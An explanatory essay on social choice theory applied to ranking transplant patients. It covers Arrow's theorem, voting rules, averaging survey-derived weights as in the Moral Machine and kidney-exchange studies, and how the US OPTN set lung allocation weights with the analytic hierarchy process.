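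Either way, one part has overruled everyone else on one pair of patients. By independence, it will do so in every profile in which people have the same views on that pair. This power extends to other pairs. Suppose that the part can always put A above C. Take a profile in which its members rank A, C, B, and everyone else puts C above both A and B. The list has A above C because the part prevails, and C above B because everyone agrees, so it must have A above B, however the people outside the part rank those two. By independence, the list must then have A above B in every profile in which all the part's members do. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, so the part is decisive.

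Arrow's theorem shows that a hospital can't find a rule without drawbacks if the rule must accept all possible rankings and use no other information. It doesn't show that group decisions are impossible or arbitrary. Arrow called his conditions value judgments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they are sometimes undesirable.

### What happens when a patient leaves the list

Most familiar voting rules violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition that has practical consequences for waiting lists. Suppose three people rank the patients A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The Borda count gives B seven points (three people × 1, plus two people × 2), A six and C two, so B is at the top of the list.

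Patient C then receives a kidney from a relative and leaves the list. Nothing else about the other two patients has changed, nor have the five people's opinions of them, but A now has three points and B has two, so A moves to the top. All five people had ranked B above C. C affected the result only because the two people who preferred B to A ranked C between B and A, which gave B an extra point over A from each of them.

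Strictly speaking, Arrow's condition concerns two profiles over the same patients, not the removal of a patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Arrow caused confusion by illustrating the condition with a candidate who dies after the voting. The condition itself is violated if C stays on the list and the two people change their ranking from B, C, A to B, A, C. A then beats B by eight points to seven, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

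Patients join and leave a transplant list all the time. If a hospital applied the Borda count to its current list, two patients could trade places just because another patient had joined or left, which would be hard to explain to the one who moved down. The hospital could instead compare every patient with a fixed set of imaginary patients, so that arrivals and departures would not affect the order of the other patients. But the result would then depend on which imaginary patients the designers chose.

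Copeland and Kemeny also violate independence. In the example with 20 people, Kemeny puts A above C, but if B leaves, C beats A by 12 to 8. They are more stable than Borda, though, when there is a Condorcet winner, a patient who beats every other patient one on one. That patient still beats all the remaining patients when any of the others leave, and so stays at the top under Copeland or Kemeny. In the example with five people, A is the Condorcet winner and comes first under both rules, with or without C.

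Some theorists think independence is too strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerry Mackie argues that the condition excludes information that is relevant in the ordinary sense, such as what voters thought of a third candidate who was on the ballot. A person who puts eight patients between A and B probably sees a bigger difference between them than someone who ranks them next to each other, and the Borda count uses this information. However, the number of patients in between is a crude measure of strength of feeling because it depends on who is on the list.

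### Ways around Arrow's theorem

A hospital may not need a rule that can handle every possible profile. In 1948, Duncan Black showed that majority voting never produces a cycle if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be arranged along a line so that each voter has a favorite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction.

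For example, an ethics committee might have to decide whether to require zero, three or six months without alcohol before listing a patient. One member prefers six months, then three, then zero. Another prefers zero, then three, then six. A third prefers three, then six, then zero. Three months beats each of the alternatives by two votes to one. It is the choice of the median member, the one whose favorite is in the middle, and Black proved that the median member's favorite always wins in this situation.

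There is no cycle because, among any three options on the line, nobody ranks the middle one last. In the cycle of A, B and C, each patient is last for a third of the group, so no arrangement along a line will work. Single-peakedness therefore seems more useful for setting policies than for ranking patients. A required number of months lies naturally on a line, but patients differ in urgency, waiting time and chance of success at once. Discussion may bring people closer to a shared line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes before-and-after evidence from deliberative polls that is consistent with this, but adds that more research is needed.

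Another option is to give up one of Arrow's other conditions. Most voting rules give up independence. Weakening the ordering condition, so that a rule must be consistent in its strict preferences but not about ties, helps less than one might expect. Allan Gibbard proved that such a rule must give each member of some group a veto. The group decides the order when its members agree, and any member can stop the list from putting a patient above one that member ranks higher. Giving up weak Pareto permits a fixed order that ignores everyone's rankings, such as a strict first-come, first-served list. Many people would consider that list fair, but it makes no use of the community's judgments.

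The remaining option is to ask people for more than a ranking. If the hospital knew how much each outcome would benefit each person, and could compare benefits between people, it could add up the benefits or give priority to whoever would be worst off. Both methods meet versions of all of Arrow's conditions. The economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring strength of preference does not remove the impossibility unless the measurements are comparable between people. This matters for individual models that score patients with a weighted sum, because two respondents' models may use different scales. One respondent's ten-point gap between two patients may not reflect a stronger view than another's two-point gap.

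Even comparable numbers can be combined in more than one way. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compares adding the benefits to different groups with multiplying them, a method known as the Nash product. Multiplying favors more equal outcomes. Suppose one health proposal gives three equal groups benefits of 101, 101 and 1, and another gives each group 51. Adding favors the unequal proposal, 203 to 153, while multiplying favors the equal one, 132,651 to 10,201.

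Moore and colleagues asked people to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals that would reduce waiting times, travel times or costs, or increase years of life, by different amounts for different groups. When the two methods disagreed, participants strongly preferred the proposal with the higher product. However, the researchers asked which proposal was "the best compromise", and that wording may have encouraged participants to choose equal outcomes. The two methods disagreed in only about 17% of the scenarios with randomly drawn benefits, and in fewer than 1% of those that used only the values 1, 51 and 101.

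People could also grade each patient's claim as, say, very strong, strong, moderate or weak. The hospital would then order patients by their median grade, the middle one when a patient's grades are sorted. If five people grade a patient very strong, strong, strong, weak and weak, the median is strong. This grade stays the same when another patient leaves the list, so median grading meets a version of Arrow's independence condition as well as his other conditions. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that voters could give this kind of information and that his theorem did not cover it.

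Like numerical scores, grades must mean the same thing to everyone. If one person calls almost every claim strong and another hardly ever does, the median reflects their standards as well as their opinions of the patients. Michael Morreau proved that when people's thresholds for each grade can differ widely, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result close to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. Median grades can also conflict with majority opinion. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, five voters grade three candidates. A has the highest average grade and B has the highest median, but C would beat either by three votes to two.

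### Strategic voting

So far, everyone has reported their true ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that no reasonable rule can guarantee that honesty is always a voter's best strategy. Their theorem covers rules that choose a winner. It shows that no rule can satisfy all of the following conditions:

- The rule accepts every possible profile of rankings.
- It always chooses exactly one winner.
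- At least three options can win under some profile.
- No single person always gets the best available option by their own ranking.
- No voter can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

The Borda count is especially easy to manipulate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B beats A by eight points to seven. If the first voter falsely ranks B last, B drops to six points and A wins. When someone objected to his rule on these grounds, Borda reportedly replied that he had intended it for honest people.

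A clinician on a hospital panel might likewise be tempted to submit a false ranking to help a patient of her own. The theorem shows only that every rule meeting the other conditions creates some opportunities like this, not that they are common. To use them, a voter needs to know a good deal about how others will vote, and for some rules, working out which false ranking would succeed is computationally very hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions experimental evidence that Kemeny's rule is difficult to manipulate in practice.

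In virtual democracy, respondents judge pairs of hypothetical patients in advance, so they can't help a favored patient by ranking a rival dishonestly low when a kidney arrives. But they can still exaggerate their views. Someone who thinks that dependents should count a little might always choose the patient with more children, to offset people who think that dependents shouldn't count at all. The model of that person's judgments would learn the exaggerated view and apply it to every later case.

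The theorem also has exceptions, which arise when its conditions aren't met. With only two patients, nobody has a reason to lie under majority rule. Nobody has a reason to lie either when everyone's preferences are single-peaked and the group chooses the median voter's favorite. For example, a committee member who wants to require six months of abstinence gains nothing by claiming to want twelve.

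### Comparing the rules

The table compares the rules for lists of three or more patients. "Most first places" is the rule that chose A in the earlier example of 100 people.

| Rule | What it guarantees | What it can do to a patient list |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | The order of two patients depends only on how people rank those two | Produce a cycle, so that there is no list |
| Most first places | A result from top choices alone | Put first a patient who would lose to every other patient one on one; leave everyone with no first places tied |
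| Borda count | A list that follows any unanimous preference and uses every position in the rankings | Pass over a Condorcet winner; reverse two patients when a third leaves |
| Copeland | A list that follows any unanimous preference, with any Condorcet winner first | Leave patients tied, especially in a cycle; change the order of two patients when a third leaves |
| Kemeny | The list with the most agreement over all pairs, with any Condorcet winner first | Leave several lists tied for best; take very long to compute; reverse two patients when a third leaves |
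| Median grade | The order of two patients stays the same when a third leaves, if people keep their grades | Leave many patients tied; pass over a Condorcet winner; reflect differences in how strictly people grade |

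## Averaging individual weights into one scoring formula

Most of the rules above use only the order in which each person ranks the patients. An individual model also gives each patient a score, and a hospital could combine these scores directly. The simplest way is to average everyone's weights for each patient attribute and rank patients with the resulting scoring formula, a weighted sum of attributes that gives each patient a priority score.

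The five people in the earlier kidney example agree about age and dependents, which put Patient A ahead by 2.0 points, but three of them subtract 0.9 points per daily drink and two subtract nothing. The average penalty is 3 × 0.9 ÷ 5 = 0.54 points per drink. Patient A has three drinks a day, so the averaged formula puts A ahead by 2.0 − 1.62 = 0.38 points. If each person's model counted as one vote, Patient B would win three to two.

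The results differ because averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores. Write β₁ to βₙ for the n people's lists of weights and x for a patient's attributes. Then:

((β₁ + … + βₙ) ÷ n) · x = (β₁·x + … + βₙ·x) ÷ n

Three people prefer B by 0.7 points each, or 2.1 in total. Two prefer A by 2.0 points each, or 4.0 in total, so A wins. A vote would count each person once, however large the gap.

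Averaging avoids several problems of the voting rules. It can't produce a cycle, and two patients keep their order when a third leaves. If every model scores one patient above another, the average does too. The hospital can also publish the formula so that patients can check their own scores. But these advantages matter only if points mean the same thing in everyone's model, and different people's models may use different scales.

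### The Moral Machine system

The first large system of this kind was for self-driving cars. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) took up the suggestion of making decisions by a vote among models of many people's values. They used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each, from Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should spare.

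In the learning step, the researchers fitted a separate set of weights for each visitor. The weights covered 23 features, including the number of victims, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and counts of characters such as girls, executives and dogs. The researchers used the Thurstone–Mosteller model, in which a person's judgment of an outcome is a weighted sum of its features plus normally distributed random noise. The probability that someone with weights β chooses outcome x over outcome z is Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model is similar but uses a slightly different curve.

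The next step was to summarize the 1.3 million individual models as one. A car about to crash has no time to consult them all, so the researchers did this in advance. Ideally, the single model's predicted rankings would match the average of everyone's predicted rankings, but the researchers found no straightforward way to compute such a model. They matched the average scores instead and proved that the plain mean of the weights gives the closest match.

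The last step was voting. For any set of outcomes, the summary model implies a probability for each possible ranking, and the researchers treated that probability as the share of voters who hold the ranking. They used swap-dominance to avoid having to choose a particular voting rule. Option X swap-dominates option Y if every ranking that puts X above Y has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with X and Y exchanged. In the earlier example of 100 people, neither A nor B swap-dominates the other. B does not dominate A because nobody ranks the patients B, A, C, while 40 people rank them A, B, C. A does not dominate B because nobody ranks them C, A, B, while 35 people rank them C, B, A.

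In the summary model, the noise is the same for every option, so an option with a higher average score swap-dominates any option with a lower one. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the top-scoring option must then win or tie for first under any rule that meets May's conditions of anonymity and neutrality and never penalizes an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Choosing the option with the most first places is one such rule, as are Borda and Copeland. The car can therefore pick the outcome with the highest score without holding a vote. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, obtained similar results with two less demanding kinds of dominance, one based on pairwise majorities and the other on positions in the rankings.

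The choice of aggregation rule still matters, and the researchers in effect made it when they averaged the voters' weights. Averaging replaced the disagreement among voters with one set of weights and some random noise, which leaves little room for voting rules to produce different results. The theorem applies to the rankings that this averaged model generates, which may not be the rankings people hold.

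They tested how much averaging distorted the result. For 3,000 sets of outcomes, they drew rankings from the individual models, applied the Borda count, and compared the winner with the averaged formula's choice. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. This is good evidence that averaging lost little on this dataset. However, both methods relied on the same individual models, and nobody knows how the 1.3 million visitors would have voted on the new cases. In a simulation with ten features and five options, models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter picked the right group winner 84.3% of the time, and models fitted to 100 did so 92.4%. The Moral Machine models were fitted to only 14 comparisons per voter for 23 features, so many of them were probably poor.

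### Weights for a kidney exchange

Around the same time, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, put survey answers from the public into an algorithm for allocating kidneys. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, either between two patients or in longer cycles. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and the researchers used the survey answers only to break these ties.

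The researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which attributes a kidney policy morally ought to consider. Age came up 80 times, health-related behavior such as drinking 53 times, and general health unrelated to kidney disease 44 times. Dependents came fourth, with 18 mentions. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

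The top three attributes, with two values each, gave eight patient profiles. A new group of 289 people then judged all 28 pairs of profiles, making 8,092 comparisons.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Comparisons won | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
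| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The researchers got these weights by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's pooled answers, not by averaging individual models. Because each person judged every pair, the weights rank the profiles in the same order as the Borda count.

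In 20 simulations of five years each, the algorithm matched about 61.7% of pairs with or without the weights. Every patient profile had roughly that chance of a match without the weights, but with them the algorithm matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the change was in pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

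The sizes of the weights are hard to interpret. The weights 1.000 and 0.236 mean that a randomly chosen respondent would pick the top profile over the next one about 81% of the time. Freedman and colleagues point out that this does not make saving the first patient four times as important. They reran the simulation with evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993, and the results hardly changed.

That finding may not hold for every exchange, because the algorithm adds up the weights of all the patients it matches. Suppose it can match either one patient from the top of the table and one from the bottom, or two from the second row. The first pair scores higher under the original weights (1.003 to 0.472), but the second scores higher under the evenly spaced weights (1.998 to 1.993). Such choices must have been rare in the simulated pool, or their effects must have canceled out.

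Freedman and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and advised against using their weights in a real exchange. Mechanical Turk workers may not represent the public, and a real system would need advice from doctors, patients and donors.

In a follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) objected to using a single set of weights. A fixed formula always breaks a tie in favor of the 30-year-old light drinker over the 30-year-old heavy drinker, even though some respondents chose the heavy drinker. Her version uses the survey answers to estimate how weights vary across the population. Each time a patient and donor join the exchange, it draws a new set of weights at random from that distribution and uses them to decide which patients to prefer for that donor's kidney.

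Freedman measured success by the matched patient's rank under the drawn weights, from 1 (best) to 8. The median across 50 simulated runs was 3.24 for her method, 3.66 for the fixed weights and 4.06 for no weights. The comparison favors her method by design, since only her method used the drawn weights to choose matches. Her method can also give two patients with the same profile different priority by chance, a drawback that the measure does not capture.

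### When one person's weights are larger

An example with three people and two attributes shows the effect of scale. The attributes are the years of life a patient would gain and the years the patient has waited. One person's weights are 10 for each year gained and 1 for each year waited, while the other two people each have weights of 0.25 and 1. A patient who would gain one more year than another patient, but has waited one year less, scores 9 points higher in the first person's model and 0.75 points lower in each of the others.

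This patient loses a majority vote two to one. The averaged weights are 3.5 and 1, which put the patient ahead by 2.5 points, because the one person who favors this patient uses larger numbers than the other two.

An obvious remedy is to normalize each person's weights (rescale them to a common total) before averaging. The analytic hierarchy process, a survey method that the US transplant system has used, does this as a standard step. The table shows several ways of handling the same three people's weights.

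| Treatment of the weights | One person (years gained, waiting) | Each of the other two | Patient's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 1 | 0.25, 1 | +2.5 |
| Each person's weights sum to 1 | 0.91, 0.09 | 0.20, 0.80 | −0.13 |
| Squares of each person's weights sum to 1 | 0.995, 0.10 | 0.24, 0.97 | −0.19 |
| Weights sum to 1, with the gain measured in months | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.02, 0.98 | +1.15 |

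Normalizing makes the average agree with the majority here, but the last row shows that the result depends on the units. Measuring the gain in months divides everyone's weight on it by 12 before the rescaling, which puts the patient back in the lead even though nobody's opinion has changed. The analyst could instead put every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, but would then have to decide what counts as 1. For example, if 1 stands for the largest gain on the current list, a new patient could change everyone's weights.

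The example also shows how far the averaged model in the Moral Machine system can differ from the voters it represents. A lead of 2.5 points implies that 99% of voters would choose this patient, since Φ(2.5) is 0.99, but the average probability across the three separate models is only 48%. Applied to the averaged model, every voting rule covered by the swap-dominance theorem would choose this patient, while a majority vote on the separate models' predictions would choose the other one.

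### Comparing strength of feeling between people

Someone might defend the raw average by saying that the first person cares more. This requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgment about how strong one person's preference is compared with another's.

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi made the best-known case for adding up utilities, the numbers economists use for how good an outcome is for someone. He assumed that each person, and the group as a whole, chooses among risky prospects consistently enough to maximize the expected value of some utility. He also assumed that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. These assumptions imply that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

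Under the second assumption, the group's utility depends only on the members' utilities. Each member values a coin flip between two outcomes at the midpoint of their utilities for those outcomes, and the group must do the same with its own utilities. A function that always turns midpoints into midpoints is linear, so the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, possibly plus a constant.

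This theorem does not determine how much weight each member gets. Harsanyi supported equal weights with a thought experiment in which an impartial person chooses for a society without knowing which member they will be. With an equal chance of being anyone, this person would maximize average utility. This requires judging whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss.

Amartya Sen worked out which comparisons between people different rules require. Adding utilities requires comparing differences, such as whether a kidney would benefit one patient more than another, but not levels, such as whether one patient is worse off than another to begin with. A rule that gives priority to the worst-off person requires comparing levels but not differences.

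In the three-person example, adding 100 points to every score in the first person's model does not affect the result, because both patients gain the same amount. Dividing all her weights by 7 does not change which of any two patients she prefers, but it cuts her 9-point gap to about 1.3, so the other two people outweigh her with a combined 1.5. An analyst who averages weights therefore needs a reason for choosing one scale over the other.

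Many economists think that no such reason exists, because nobody can observe another person's feelings on a common scale. Ng disagrees in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* and proposes the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as a common unit. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that using richer information about well-being is the most promising way to escape Arrow's theorem. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, Baccelli (2022) reassesses the older view that escaping the theorem requires comparing well-being between people. He argues that this view is false if taken narrowly, but that a revised version survives.

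Relative utilitarianism is one rule that avoids the comparisons. It rescales each person's scores so that their best available option gets 1 and their worst gets 0, then adds up the scores across people. With two patients, this is a majority vote. With three or more, it partly reflects how strongly people prefer one patient to another, but the order of two patients can reverse when another patient leaves, as under the Borda count. Freedman's follow-up system similarly rescales each drawn set of scores to run from 0 to 1.

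Even if interpersonal comparisons are valid, pairwise surveys are a doubtful source of them, because the size of a fitted weight depends largely on how consistently a person answers. Suppose two respondents judge pairs of patients who differ only by one year of waiting. One picks the patient who has waited longer 99% of the time, and the other 75%. The Thurstone–Mosteller model gives the first a weight of 2.33 and the second a weight of 0.67. But the second may care just as much about waiting time and have answered less consistently because they were on a phone in a noisy room. If someone's answers fit a weighted sum perfectly, no finite set of weights fits best, and the size of the fitted weights depends on the limit the software imposes.

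Harsanyi's argument also concerns how well off people are. The survey scores instead express respondents' opinions about who should get the kidney, and the respondents are not the patients. A respondent with strong views on drinking does not benefit more than others when a hospital adopts those views. This seems to me a deeper problem than noise, since it would remain even if everyone answered perfectly.

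### How a minority fares

Rescaling everyone's weights to the same length stops anyone from gaining influence by using larger weights, but it does not give a minority influence in proportion to its size. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed this in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* using a model with two groups. Everyone within a group has the same weights, and the squares of each person's weights sum to 1, so the two groups' weights can differ only in direction. The model also assumes that the differences between the options are equally likely to point in any direction.

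Under these assumptions, the share of pairs on which the two groups disagree is the angle between their directions divided by 180°. The averaged direction lies between the two. The minority wins a share of these disputes equal to the angle between the average and the majority's direction, divided by the angle between the two groups' directions. The table applies this formula to a minority of 30%.

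| Angle between the groups | Pairs they disagree about | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

The minority always wins less than 30% of disputes, and its share is smallest when it disagrees most with the majority. When the two groups' weights point in nearly opposite directions, the minority's weights mostly cancel part of the majority's. This shortens the average but barely changes its direction, and only the direction affects the ranking. A majority vote would still be worse for the minority, which would lose every dispute in this model.

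Strategic reporting removes even this partial influence. Suppose 70% of people care only about waiting time and 30% care only about years gained. If everyone reports honestly, the averaged weights are 0.7 for waiting time and 0.3 for years gained. But the majority could claim weights of 0.90 for waiting time and −0.43 for years gained, as if living longer counted against a patient. The average weight on years gained would then be 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3, or about zero, so the majority would win every dispute.

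Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. The majority therefore gets its way completely in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group would gain by changing its report. There is no stable outcome if the groups have nearly opposite views and are similar in size. For a 30% minority, this happens once the angle reaches about 155°.

These results assume that people report their weights directly and know the other group's size and views. Survey respondents would rarely know this, but members of a hospital panel might come closer to knowing it, as might a patient organization that tells its supporters how to answer.

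One alternative is to take the median of each weight instead of the mean. In the two-group model, this gives nobody a reason to lie, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Another alternative, called randomized dictatorship, is to pick one person at random and use that person's weights for everyone. This also gives nobody a reason to lie, and a 30% minority has a 30% chance of deciding. But a single draw ignores everyone else, which is hard to defend for something as serious as a transplant list. Freedman's method makes many draws, which spreads the luck across cases, while proportional rules are designed to give each group its share of decisions without a lottery.

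Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula alone can settle conflicts of values, and they recommend giving people ways to debate their differences as well as vote on them.

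## How the US transplant system turns community judgments into priority scores

The US transplant network (OPTN) used both a formula and committee discussion when it rewrote its rules for donated lungs. It asked patients, clinicians and others how much each patient attribute should count, then turned their answers into weights. A committee discussed these weights and chose different ones. The resulting approach, continuous distribution, has ranked lung candidates since March 9, 2023, according to a timeline from the Organ Donation Alliance (2024).

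### The composite allocation score

The previous rules used a Lung Allocation Score, which combined two forecasts: how many days of the next year a patient would live without a transplant, and how many days of the first year they would live with one. The raw score was the second number minus twice the first, then rescaled to run from 0 to 100. A patient expected to live 100 days without new lungs and 300 days with them scored 76. One expected to live 300 days without them and 340 with them scored 43. Doubling the first number was a moral decision, because it gave urgency twice the weight of survival after the operation.

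The old rules also sorted candidates into classes with hard boundaries, such as inside or outside a circle around the donor's hospital. A patient just outside the circle could rank below less urgent patients just inside it.

Continuous distribution replaces the classes with a scoring formula, in which each patient has a rating from 0 to 1 on every attribute. The weighted total of these ratings is the composite allocation score. The table applies the formula to two invented patients, using the lung committee's weights as of January 2021 (OPTN, 2021). "Candidate biology" covers blood type, antibodies and height, which can make a suitable donor hard to find. "Placement efficiency" covers the distance and cost of getting the lungs to the patient.

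| Attribute | Weight | Adult's rating | Adult's points | Child's rating | Child's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 29 | 0.9 | 26.1 | 0.3 | 8.7 |
| Survival after transplant | 13 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.7 | 9.1 |
| Candidate biology | 17 | 0.4 | 6.8 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| Under 18 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 31.0 |
| Prior living donor | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Placement efficiency | 6 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
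| Total | 100 | | 44.2 | | 54.6 |

The child ranks first even though the adult's need is far more urgent. Doctors and statisticians can estimate most of the ratings from clinical data, but they can't use data to show that being under 18 should be worth 31 points.

### The analytic hierarchy process

The network set the weights using the analytic hierarchy process, a survey method that Thomas Saaty published in 1977. Respondents compare two attributes at a time, instead of two patients. They decide which attribute should matter more if all else is equal, and rate how much more on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely). The method treats each rating as a ratio, so a 3 means that the first attribute is three times as important as the second, and the opposite preference counts as 1/3.

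Suppose a respondent says that urgency is twice as important as survival, survival three times as important as placement, and urgency four times as important as placement. One way to get her weights is to take the geometric mean of each attribute's ratios, including its ratio of 1 to itself:

- Urgency: (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2.00
- Survival: (1/2 × 1 × 3)^(1/3) = 1.14
- Placement: (1/4 × 1/3 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.44

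Dividing each number by the sum of all three gives weights of 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12. Saaty's own method takes the weights from the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios. With three attributes, the two methods always give the same weights.

Her answers are slightly inconsistent, since 2 × 3 is 6 and she said 4. The consistency check measures this using the table's largest eigenvalue, λ, which equals the number of attributes, n, if the ratios fit together perfectly and is larger otherwise. Analysts divide the consistency index, (λ − n) ÷ (n − 1), by its average for randomly chosen answers, about 0.58 for three attributes, and by convention accept a result below 0.1. Her result is 0.016. If she had instead called placement twice as important as urgency, her preferences would have formed a cycle, her result would have been 0.63, and an analyst would have asked her to reconsider. The check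 can't show that her values are mistaken, since someone who cares only about transport costs can be perfectly consistent.

The lung exercise asked participants to compare six attributes in pairs, which makes 15 comparisons, and added one question about two kinds of placement cost. In *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, Alcorn (2020) reported to the network's lung committee that the average participant spent eight minutes on the exercise, or about half a minute per comparison.

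### Combining the ratios

So far, the method has produced one person's weights, and there are several ways to get a group's weights from here. Suppose three people compare two attributes. One judges attribute 1 to be nine times as important as attribute 2, and the other two each judge it to be a third as important.

| How the analyst combines the answers | Group weight of attribute 1 |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the ratios 9, 1/3 and 1/3 | 0.50 |
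| Mean of the individual weights 0.90, 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary mean of the ratios | 0.76 |
| Ordinary mean of the ratios, with attribute 2 listed first | 0.33 |
| Median ratio | 0.25 |

Two of the three voters rank attribute 1 second. The geometric mean weights the attributes equally, while the mean of the individual weights gives attribute 1 slightly less weight. That small difference can decide who gets an organ. Suppose one patient scores 0.80 on attribute 1 and 0.50 on attribute 2, while another scores 0.50 and 0.78. The first patient leads by 0.65 to 0.64 under the geometric mean but trails by 0.64 to 0.65 under the mean of the individual weights.

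The ordinary mean of the ratios is a poor choice because its result depends on which attribute comes first in the question. The geometric mean avoids this problem and gives the same final weights whether the analyst combines the ratios or the individual weights. But it allows one strongly worded answer to outweigh several mild ones. An answer of 9 counts exactly twice as much as an answer of 3, so one "extreme" preference cancels two opposing "moderate" ones. Like averaging weights, this method assumes that strength of preference can be compared between people, though the cap at 9 limits how far anyone can exaggerate.

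In his summary of the lung exercise, Alcorn writes only that the comparisons "were then aggregated into overall preferences". An appendix gives one combined ratio for each pair and each group of participants, which suggests that the analysts combined ratios within each group before calculating that group's weights. Alcorn presents two sets of overall results, one counting every participant equally and one counting every group equally.

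### Who took part in the lung exercise

The network ran the exercise in August and September 2020, and 196 people completed it. Of these, 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients, a category that included relatives and donors. Another 9% worked for organ procurement organizations, which recover organs from donors, 7% were other professionals, 5% were members of the public and 4% worked in tissue-matching laboratories. According to notes from the network's lung committee meeting on October 15, two-thirds of the patient group were transplant recipients or their relatives (OPTN, 2020). Only 17% of the patient group, about ten people, were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was.

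Many of the patients lived near Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. Staff at UNOS, the nonprofit that ran the network for the government, told the committee that informed participation mattered more than a very large sample. Alcorn likewise warned the committee that the exercise was not a public opinion survey.

Counting every participant equally favors the hospital professionals, who were the largest group. If the six groups count equally instead, the roughly ten members of the public have as much say as the 86 or so hospital professionals, so an answer from a member of the public counts almost nine times as much as one from a professional. Alcorn's report uses this second method in its comparison with current policy.

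The groups disagreed most about prior living donors, people who gave an organ earlier in life and now need one. Staff of organ procurement organizations ranked prior living donation first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. Procurement staff also gave placement efficiency more weight than any other group did. Hospital professionals were the only group to rank medical urgency first. On average, the groups ranked being under 18 highest and placement efficiency lowest.

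The old score gave urgency 67% of the weight and survival after transplant 33%. Every group wanted survival to count for more. Hospital professionals stayed closest to the old split, giving survival 44%, while the general public nearly reversed it, giving survival 64%.

These averages hide a good deal of disagreement within groups. When comparing urgency with survival, both patients and hospital professionals gave some extreme answers in each direction, and both groups' averages came out near the middle. In the three-person example, the geometric mean likewise gives attribute 1 a weight of 0.50, although nobody in the group thinks the attributes are equally important.

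### How the weights changed

The committee compared the community's weights with those from its own members, who had done the same exercise, and with an estimate of the weights implicit in the old rules. The research firm RTI International made this estimate using revealed preference analysis, which looked for the points system that best reproduced the old rules' rankings of real candidates. The table shows all three sets, along with the committee's final weights. The community column counts the six groups equally.

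| Attribute | Old rules (%) | Community (%) | Committee, October 2020 (%) | Committee, January 2021 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7 | 18 | 27 | 29 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 | 10 | 13 |
| Candidate biology | 5 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Under 18 | 4 | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| Prior living donor | – | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| Placement efficiency | 81 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

This section gives the committee's October weight for candidate biology as 19% because the 10% in Alcorn's report appears to be a misprint. With 10%, the column adds up to only 91%. Using 19% brings it to 100% and also matches the 54% total he reports for the committee's three equity attributes.

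The old rules' 81% weight for placement efficiency depends on the range of distances used to calculate it. RTI's analysis compared a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, farther than lungs could realistically travel. With less extreme distances, placement still had the largest weight, but it was far below 81%. A weight therefore means little unless people know which two patients the ratings of 0 and 1 describe, and a survey question about "placement efficiency" in general does not include that information.

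UNOS staff asked committee members to read the community's comments and look for reasons behind the answers they disagreed with. Members sometimes had to explain the benefits of the opposing view and the weaknesses of their own. The OPTN (2020) noted on October 23 that they had gone through the pairs one by one and taken informal polls, and that they were due to repeat the exercise that day.

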